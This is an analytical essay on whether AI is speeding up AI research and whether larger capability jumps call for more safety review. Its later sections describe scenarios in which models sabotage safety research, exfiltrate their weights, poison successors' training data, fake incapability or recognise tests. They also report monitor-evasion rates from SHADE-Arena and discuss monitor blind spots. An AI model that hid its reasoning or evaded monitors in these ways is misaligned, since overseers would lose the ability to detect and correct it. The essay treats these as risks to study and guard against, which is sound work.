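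| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | no ceiling |

Whenever σ is below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. The more easily a company can use chips in place of people, the more chips per employee it buys when that happens. These companies bought many more chips per employee, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

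Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its frontier models, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more of these experiments.

The results conflict because computing power got cheaper, while frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment of frontier size got more expensive. In both calculations, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on staff. If they needed raw computing power, they were switching to the cheaper input, which suggests that computing and staff are substitutes. If they needed frontier-sized experiments, they were spending more on the input whose price was rising faster,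 which suggests they couldn't do without those experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

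The underlying disagreement is whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't help because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful, and an experiment that matches it still needs as large a share of the chips. Researchers would have to get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

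METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled is evidence against only the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, or that many new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much the finding shows about labour. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to calculate that if Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no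 extra help from AI.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the labour. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies. The researchers estimated how long the company would need to make progress that would otherwise take several years or decades.

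| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5×; 2–2.5×; 3× |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10×; 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3×; 5–10× |

Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, though only one person answered 20 and the lowest answer was 1.5. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink over longer periods, while Researcher 5 expected it to grow.

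Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and their numbers are consistent with this. Under Cotra's formula, 900 times the labour would make methods improve 30 times as fast, and overall progress about 15 to 20 times as fast. Four of the five expected less. This could be partly because 30 copies working side by side would duplicate some of each other's work, giving the company less than 900 times the useful labour.

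The researchers also disagreed widely about small experiments. One thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if AI ran experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible, and another thought it would go ten times as fast. A third said small tests can mislead. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

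Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews took place before reasoning models appeared. The scenario fixes the copies' abilities at the level of the staff they replace, so the range of 2 to 20 describes an initial speed-up and excludes the feedback loop in which the copies keep improving.

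### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts give dates for milestones rather than the speed of progress. One exception is *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025 that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events in general, how likely a threefold acceleration was. Acceleration of that size meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median probability was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

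The participants then had to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' hardly changed. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would be able to do such projects. But the groups were small, and on several questions individual answers differed by orders of magnitude.

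In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate from METR's report that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this was below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

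Their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher come from several methods.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does with little supervision | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
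| Extend staff's own estimates of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods rely heavily on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic and its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date comes from the model that had failed to predict the present. Keeping only the results that match the present may just select that model's most extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

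Cotra's simpler extrapolation is that better AI speeds up researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. If this compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, describes the pattern as an overall speed-up of 2, then 4, then 8. Each doubling requires a much larger increase in researcher uplift. Cotra's formula gives an uplift of 6 to 9 for an overall speed-up of 2, 30 to 49 for a speed-up of 4, and about 130 to 225 for a speed-up of 8. These figures don't yet account for ideas getting harder to find. A year of progress at about twice the old pace doesn't show that AI can increase researcher uplift by that much.

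In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two guests disagreed about how likely a software-only feedback loop is to take off within three years, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10–20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that AI could keep using a fixed pool of chips and data so much more efficiently. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

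Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Becoming expert in other fields may require data from those fields, which could take a long time to collect, and METR's report has no evidence about this. Tadepalli doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. If it did, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which Tadepalli translates into an uplift of about 1.3. However, OpenAI's question compared its current models with GPT-5.2, so the uplift over having no AI would be larger.

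### From faster progress to bigger jumps

Each jump is the rate of progress multiplied by the interval. The table begins with the worked example's 12-fold annual growth in effective compute and the 14 points a year that the best models had been gaining on Epoch AI's index.

| Pace of progress | Jump after three months | Jump after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 1.9×, or 3.5 points | 3.5×, or 7 points |
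| 2 times as fast (bottom of the interview range) | 3.5×, or 7 points | 12×, or 14 points |
| 3 times as fast (the pilot survey's threshold) | 6.4×, or 10.5 points | 42×, or 21 points |
| 20 times as fast (top of the interview range) | 250,000×, or 70 points | 62 billion×, or 140 points |

At three times the original pace, a model released six months after its predecessor would be 21 points ahead, nearly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At 20 times the pace, it would include ten years of progress at the original pace. The numbers in that row are far beyond anything researchers have observed, and they were calculated without any limit on what better software can do.

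The conversion assumes that developers don't shorten the interval as research speeds up, and that they put all their progress into the new model rather than into updates or cheaper versions of old ones. It also assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute keeps adding about 13 points. The speeds have different baselines, because the pilot survey compared future progress with 2018 to 2024, while the interviewees compared it with the years just before March 2024.

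Finally, the table assumes a constant pace between one model and the next, but a feedback loop could change the pace considerably in that time. If it rose steadily from two to four times the original pace over six months, it would average about 2.9 times the original. The new model would then have 36 times the effective compute of its predecessor, three times the amount forecast from the starting pace.

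## Why would a bigger jump call for more review?

A developer that makes bigger jumps needs fewer of them to reach the same capability. A big jump therefore justifies extra review only if it is riskier than the smaller jumps it replaces combined, for example if one jump of size 2 is more dangerous than two jumps of size 1.

Suppose a jump of size 1 brings one unit of expected harm. If risk is proportional to size, a jump of size 2 brings two units, the same as two small jumps, but that total now depends on one decision instead of two. If risk grows with the square of size, the single jump brings four units, twice as much as the two small ones together. Risk could also grow more slowly than size. If it grew with the square root of size, the single jump would bring about 1.4 units and be safer than the two small ones.

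More generally, suppose a jump of size d brings d^p units of harm. A developer that covers a total distance D in n equal jumps then faces

n × (D/n)^p = D^p × n^(1 − p)

The number of jumps makes no difference when p is 1, but when p is 2 the total risk is D²/n, so doubling the number of jumps halves it.

If risk is proportional to the size of a jump, the decision about the big jump deserves as much review as the two small decisions combined, but the company doesn't need to do more review over the year. Bigger jumps call for more total review only if risk grows faster than size.

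Faster research is a separate reason for more review, because more progress in a year brings more risk, however many models that progress is spread across. The table separates this effect from the effect of bigger jumps for a company that starts out making two models a year.

| | Models a year | Size of each jump | Yearly risk if proportional | Yearly risk if squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
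| Double the pace, same interval | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Double the pace, half the interval | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The squared rule would hold if doubling the size of a jump doubled both the chance of a bad surprise and the damage it did. Suppose a jump of size 1 has a 1% chance of bringing a danger nobody has prepared for, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is one unit. A jump of size 2 would then have a 2% chance of doing 200 units of harm, so the expected harm would be four units. The doubling is an assumption rather than a measurement, and the real relationship could be milder or steeper.

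The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

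The test also works without a scale. Suppose A is the current model, C is a much stronger one, and B is somewhere in between. Going straight from A to C is riskier than stopping at B only if people would learn or change something at B. So anyone who thinks big jumps are disproportionately risky has to say what useful thing happens at the stop.

### Safety evidence carried over from earlier models

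Developers can use the evidence they gather about B to judge C. They rely heavily on this evidence because a full safety analysis is slow. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes one for Claude Opus 4 that took Anthropic six months and required information from hundreds of people.

In its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic (2025) examined whether Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic wanted this conclusion to apply to later models too, so it listed the claims the conclusion depended on and gave examples of changes that would put each claim in doubt. Four of these changes concern the size of a jump or how well people can see what a new model does.

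| Claim | Change that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning as the last covered model, or a gain from pretraining equivalent to five times the computing power |
| The alignment audit still works | Reasoning better than Opus 4's by at least three months of early-2025 progress |
| Tests can detect skill at deception | Less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests |
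| People can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of its behaviour in a risky setting |

Opus 4.1 was a moderate improvement and passed, with a shorter audit to check that its behaviour had not worsened. Sonnet 4.5 did not pass, because it was more capable and better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 four weeks before it finalised the report, so the finished analysis no longer covered the company's best model.

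METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, both for Opus 4 and for other models within the stated scope. But the judgement that Opus 4 was only a moderate step up relied partly on Anthropic's estimate of how much effective compute had grown since the previous model. Anthropic showed METR this estimate but removed it from the public version, and METR could not directly verify it.

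Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be faking its limits would be much weaker after a large jump in capability. Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes, which was reassuring because complicated sabotage would take longer. Anthropic thought these failures were real partly because each model had been only a little more reliable than the one before. For the failures to be fake, models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable, able to hide it and inclined to do so. Such a sudden change is hard to believe when models improve in small steps.

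In the worked example, a model that came six months after its predecessor had 3.5 times the effective compute, within Anthropic's fivefold limit. After the speed-up, it had 10.4 times as much, well over the limit. Two jumps of about 3.2× would reach the same level while each staying within the limit. Stopping at B, the model between the two jumps, does help here, as long as somebody studies it.

Without that study, a developer could make a jump of any size through a series of small steps. The fivefold limit is measured from the last model the report covered, so each approved model becomes the starting point for the next. Anthropic's three-month limit on reasoning is stricter because it is always measured from Opus 4.

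Factors other than size can also break the connection. Anthropic warned that even a little extra training can change a model's behaviour significantly, and exempted only very small updates from a new audit. According to a review by METR (2026), Anthropic claimed in its later report on Opus 4.6 that any model it trained in the near future with its current standard practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. If goals depend mostly on training methods, a big jump made with familiar methods could be safer than a small one made with new methods.

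### Tests that can no longer measure the model

When old evidence no longer applies, reviewers have to rely on tests of the new model, and many of those tests have become too easy. Most of the tasks METR originally used to estimate time horizons took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 models' time horizons were passing eight hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person rather than timing anyone. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound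 of 16 hours.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

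Long tasks and tasks with no single right answer are both hard to build tests around. To time a task that takes a month, someone has to pay an expert to work on it for a month. When a task has no single right answer, such as choosing a research direction, people have to grade it because a computer can't.

Big jumps make the problem worse because they give testers less warning. Anthropic's scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from below 10% with Opus 4.5 to 88% with Fable 5. It released several models in between, so testers had a chance to see this and write harder problems. If a developer had made the same 12.5-point advance in one step, the test would have gone straight from too hard to nearly too easy. The gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was almost that large.

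A model may also behave well in tests of its goals only because it recognises that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. METR had raised a similar concern about Opus 4, suggesting that it could learn to recognise a test without ever writing that it had. However, test awareness can increase without a big jump. Anthropic found the same increase in Haiku 4.5, its small model, as in Sonnet 4.5.

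The measurement problem is less severe for trends than for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were systematically off. Such an error would shift all models' horizons together, so it matters less for the size of a jump than for whether a model has reached some dangerous level, which release decisions often depend on.

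Tests can also make a jump look more important than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from real work inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as what OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as what Google found. If real ability lags that far behind, a large jump on a test may change much less in practice. But the gap gives reviewers another uncertainty to resolve, and it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

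Outside testers also can't always keep up. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. Anthropic has responded to the difficulty by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model stronger than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model is capable enough to need one.

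### Fewer corrections along the way

People also find faults in each model and fix them in the next. During its 2025 review, METR asked whether Anthropic's training could have discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the effect was negligible, but after looking further, it found that this might not be true and revised parts of its report. It moved away from this kind of training with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Cotra notes that in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

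If developers skip B, faults that would have appeared in B appear for the first time in C, where they can do more damage. This is probably the clearest reason to expect risk to grow faster than the size of a jump. But some faults may appear only in models more capable than B, and stopping at B wouldn't reveal those.

Corrections also take time. METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July 2026 models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the assessment covered. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's internal index rises by about nine points in 16 weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave a less reassuring verdict in its August 2026 risk report than in February's. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that contractors' conversations with its models had gone without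 biological-weapons filters for eleven months, long enough for the company to release several new models.

The rest of society adjusts even more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to understand what a new technology does and respond to it, and that workers may lose jobs faster than they can retrain. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Anthropic reports that the main difficulty in cyber defence has since moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

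For this kind of adaptation, the number of jumps matters less than the date C arrives. A software company that needs six months to fix its products has no more time with a stop at B if C arrives on the same date either way. It can use the stop to learn more about what to fix, and perhaps use B to help fix it. A developer can provide some of the same benefit after a large jump by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

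Large jumps may prompt responses that small ones don't. Chan and colleagues suggest that rapid progress could draw policymakers' attention and speed up reform, although it could also push them into hasty rules. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview after a conspicuous advance. A company that reached the same level of capability through five unremarkable updates might never have considered withholding one.

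### Harm that begins before release

A review just before release misses anything that goes wrong while the model is being used inside the company. The 2025 pilot report examined nine ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and most of them could begin with internal use. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in the company's code, start unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, or send out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtained the weights, including an outside thief, could run the model without the company's safeguards.

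A model could also tamper with the data used to train its successor. This is how a large jump in capability could do disproportionate damage. A more capable model does more of the work on the next one, so it has more chances to introduce a flaw, and it may also be better at hiding what it does. If both grow with capability, the risk grows faster than either. Anthropic judged all these risks low for Opus 4, partly because the model was bad at complicated tasks, but that kind of evidence no longer holds after a large jump.

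AI companies already use models that are unavailable to the public. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, discusses an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A review required only at release would not cover Model 2, even if that model did a large share of the work on the next public one.

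Anthropic did have some checks before release in 2025. In Opus 4's first week of internal use, an older model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 records of the new model's coding work, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. Anthropic also expected its staff to use a new model more cautiously for the first few days. But these checks happen after internal use has begun. The danger of harm before release is therefore mainly a reason to review models earlier, and it would apply even if jumps stayed the same size.

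### Bigger benefits and more reliable models

A larger jump also brings larger benefits, and the test should treat benefits and harms alike. Suppose each unit of progress brings three units of benefit, while harm grows with the square of the jump.

| Jump | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Three jumps of 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

On these numbers, a developer should take three small steps rather than one big one, which would also give people part of the benefit sooner. But benefit, like harm, may grow faster than the size of the step. A model that can complete 31 of the 32 stages of designing a drug may be of little use until it can do the remaining one. If benefit and harm both grow with the square of the step's size, the table gives no reason to prefer small steps, and the choice depends on whether the benefit or the harm is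 larger to begin with.

More capable models may also make fewer mistakes. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less over the past year. Many of them think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

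Total defects can rise even if code has fewer defects per line. With engineers adding eight times as much code as in 2024, defects per line would have to fall by seven-eighths to keep the total constant. A model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes may also be no less likely to mislead people on purpose. The mistakes that remain may be harder to find. For example, Chan and colleagues mention that research could use new mathematics its human reviewers don't understand.

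A stronger reply is that AI work leaves fuller records, and there is experimental evidence that these help. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs, a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, looks for anything suspicious. The 2025 pilot report gives the share of attempts in which the model carried out the harmful task without arousing much suspicion.

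| What the monitor could see | Sonnet 3.7 evaded it | Opus 4 evaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and written reasoning | 11% | 0% |
| Actions only, with reasoning in a private scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| Actions only, with no separate reasoning | 11% | 17% |

When Opus 4 reasoned where the monitor could read it, it kept mentioning the secret task, even after instructions not to. This written record made it less dangerous than its weaker predecessor, but it was more dangerous than that predecessor without the record. The benefit therefore depends on models continuing to reason in words that reflect what they are doing. METR doubted this was guaranteed even for Opus 4, since a model might hide simple intentions without any written reasoning. Anthropic said a competitive model that did much more of its reasoning outside readable text would probably require a completely revised risk report.

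### How well can AI do the reviewing?

Even perfect records are useful only if someone reads them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. An engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much. Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold uplift for researchers suggests that the problem extends beyond code.

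People had already begun to skip some checks in 2025. Anthropic's coding agent was supposed to show users unusual commands before running them, but most users automatically approved code changes and some commands. The company also found that the check was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant.

AI reviewers can read everything, and the evidence suggests that they catch a useful share of problems. Anthropic's AI reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in. In a retrospective test, it caught a third of the bugs, which is better than it may sound because those bugs had got past some very good engineers, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. If bugs per line stayed constant while output rose eightfold, a reviewer that caught a third of them would leave more than five times as many as before. A test on known bugs also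 can't measure how many false alarms the tool would raise in daily use.

Monitors that look for deliberate sabotage did somewhat better in tests. One based on Sonnet 3.7 caught 50% of subtle attacks constructed by Anthropic and 70% of a simpler set, while wrongly flagging about 0.1% of ordinary actions. Someone still has to read what the monitor flags. At that rate, 50,000 harmless actions a week would produce about 50 false alarms, and ten times as much AI work would produce about 500.

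A monitor that catches each suspicious action half the time gives good protection against a plan that takes many steps. If the chances were independent, a model that needed five suspicious actions would get away with all of them about 3% of the time, but a single decisive action would get past the monitor half the time. The chances aren't independent, however, because a model that finds one blind spot can use it again.

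Deciding whether to train or release a model requires another kind of review, and here AI has done worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. AI reviewers can reduce how much code people need to check, but there is little evidence yet that they can judge whether the tests of a new model are good enough.

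A large jump in capability could produce much better reviewers, but the developer would need a reason to trust them. Anthropic trusted Sonnet 3.7 to help evaluate Opus 4 mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking its work, and partly because it had behaved as expected in months of real use. After a small jump, a developer can review the new model with the previous one, which is well understood and almost as capable. After a large jump, the old model may miss too much, and the new one has no track record. In 2025 Anthropic usually used the same model to do the work and to monitor it, after checking that the model caught constructed attacks about as well as a weaker model did.

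## What does stronger review cost when research moves fast?

The main objection to stronger review is that a pause in work loses more progress as research speeds up. Suppose a company stops work for two months while reviewers examine a model. At three times the old pace, it gives up as much progress as six months used to bring, or about 7 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 2.3.

Review delays the benefits of that progress but doesn't prevent them. Someone waiting for a drug that AI helps to design waits two extra months whether research is fast or slow. But fast research produces three times as many such advances in a year, and the review delays all of them. For some people, the benefits will come too late. Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

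Reviews also take up more of the year when models come more often. In the worked example, the developer made a model every six months, and after the speed-up it had to make one every 3.2 months to keep the jumps between models the same size. If all work stops for two months after each model, reviews take up 25% of the time before the speed-up and 38% after it. Progress after the speed-up is then less than 1.2 times as fast as the original pace without reviews, rather than 1.9 times.

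### How much of its lead a company loses

Stopping also lets rivals catch up. Suppose research has become three times as fast and the leading company stops for two months.

| Who has sped up | Lead before the review | Rival's gain in two months | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 points (6 months) | 2.3 points | a third |
| Both, with the lead unchanged in points | 7 points (2 months) | 7 points | all of it |
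| Both, with the lead unchanged in months | 21 points (6 months) | 7 points | a third |
| Only the leader | 7 points (6 months) | 2.3 points | a third |

Faster research makes a review more dangerous to the leader only if rivals also speed up and the lead shrinks in calendar time. If only the leader speeds up, it is in the best position to pause for a review, because it regains the lost 2.3 points within a month of resuming.

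In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A two-month review could therefore use up most of a US company's lead over another US company, but a much smaller part of its lead over China.

### Progress that builds up during a review

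A company can also continue its research while reviewers work. This avoids much of the delay but creates a less obvious cost, because the next model inherits everything that researchers have learned in the meantime. In the worked example after the speed-up, effective compute grows 108× a year, so a model that arrives after 3.2 months is a 3.5× jump. If the company has to wait two more months for a review before it can train that model, the jump becomes

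108^(5.2/12) ≈ 7.6×

Review can therefore make the jumps larger, even though it is meant to make them safer. A 7.6× jump is well above Anthropic's fivefold limit for relying on earlier safety evidence. At the original pace, the same two months would have raised the jump only from 3.5× to 5.2×.

The effect can feed on itself, because a bigger jump may need a longer review, during which more progress builds up. Let T be the interval without review, g the monthly rate of progress, and k the months of review needed for each unit of jump on the logarithmic scale. If the jumps settle at a steady size, that size satisfies

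jump = g × (T + k × jump), so jump = gT / (1 − gk)

Suppose reviewers need two months for a 3.5× jump, which makes k about 1.6. At the original pace, jumps settle at about 6.4×, with reviews of three months. After the 1.9-fold speed-up, jumps settle at about 28×, with reviews of more than five months. At three times the original pace, gk reaches 1 and jumps never settle, because more progress builds up during each review than during the last. But if AI halved the time reviewers needed for a jump of a given size, jumps after the 1.9-fold speed-up would settle at about 6.1×. Reviewers can keep jumps from growing if review speeds up about as much as research does.

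Slowing research during the review also helps. The table shows the next jump after a two-month review in the worked example.

| During the review | Next jump |
|---|---|
| Research and computing power advance at full speed | 7.6× |
| Both advance at half speed | 5.1× |
| Research stops, but new chips keep arriving | 4.4× |
| Both stop | 3.5× |

A company that slows one project may not slow its research as a whole, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed.

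Another option is to train and test a model partway. Two steps of about 2.8× together equal one of 7.6×, although the extra model needs its own review. A third option is to review while training continues. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and that they assess training methods as well as finished models. Evaluators who already know how a company trained a model have less to learn when it is finished.

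This accumulation doesn't happen if the review delays only the release. A company can hold back every model for two months and still train each successor on schedule, which leaves the intervals and jumps unchanged. But it is then building the next model before the review of the last one is finished, and it may be using the unreviewed model to build it.

Anthropic has announced a delay aimed at that problem. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the rule experimental. The wait slows research only slightly because work can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, Anthropic loses about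 a day and a half of progress by waiting, and the next jump in capability is slightly smaller. But 14 days is short compared with the ten weeks METR took for its 2025 review.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said there had been no incident or credible fear of one, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

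At 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is about three points on Anthropic's internal index. The company may not lose all of that, because its researchers can keep improving the methods for the delayed model. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That makes the delay set Anthropic back further, but it should also reduce how much progress builds up before January.

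Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic may just have finished pretraining some models and have planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's published loss curve includes a strong unreleased model from November, which is consistent with this suspicion but also with a genuine delay. A third commenter replies that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it.

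*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public. This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because investors may value a reputation for caution even when a delay reduces sales. But it does count against the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

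### Would a pause by one company achieve anything?

Anthropic argued in June that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause. A pause by one company would change which company leads without starting the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. If it let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe.

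In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, but it took them decades. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

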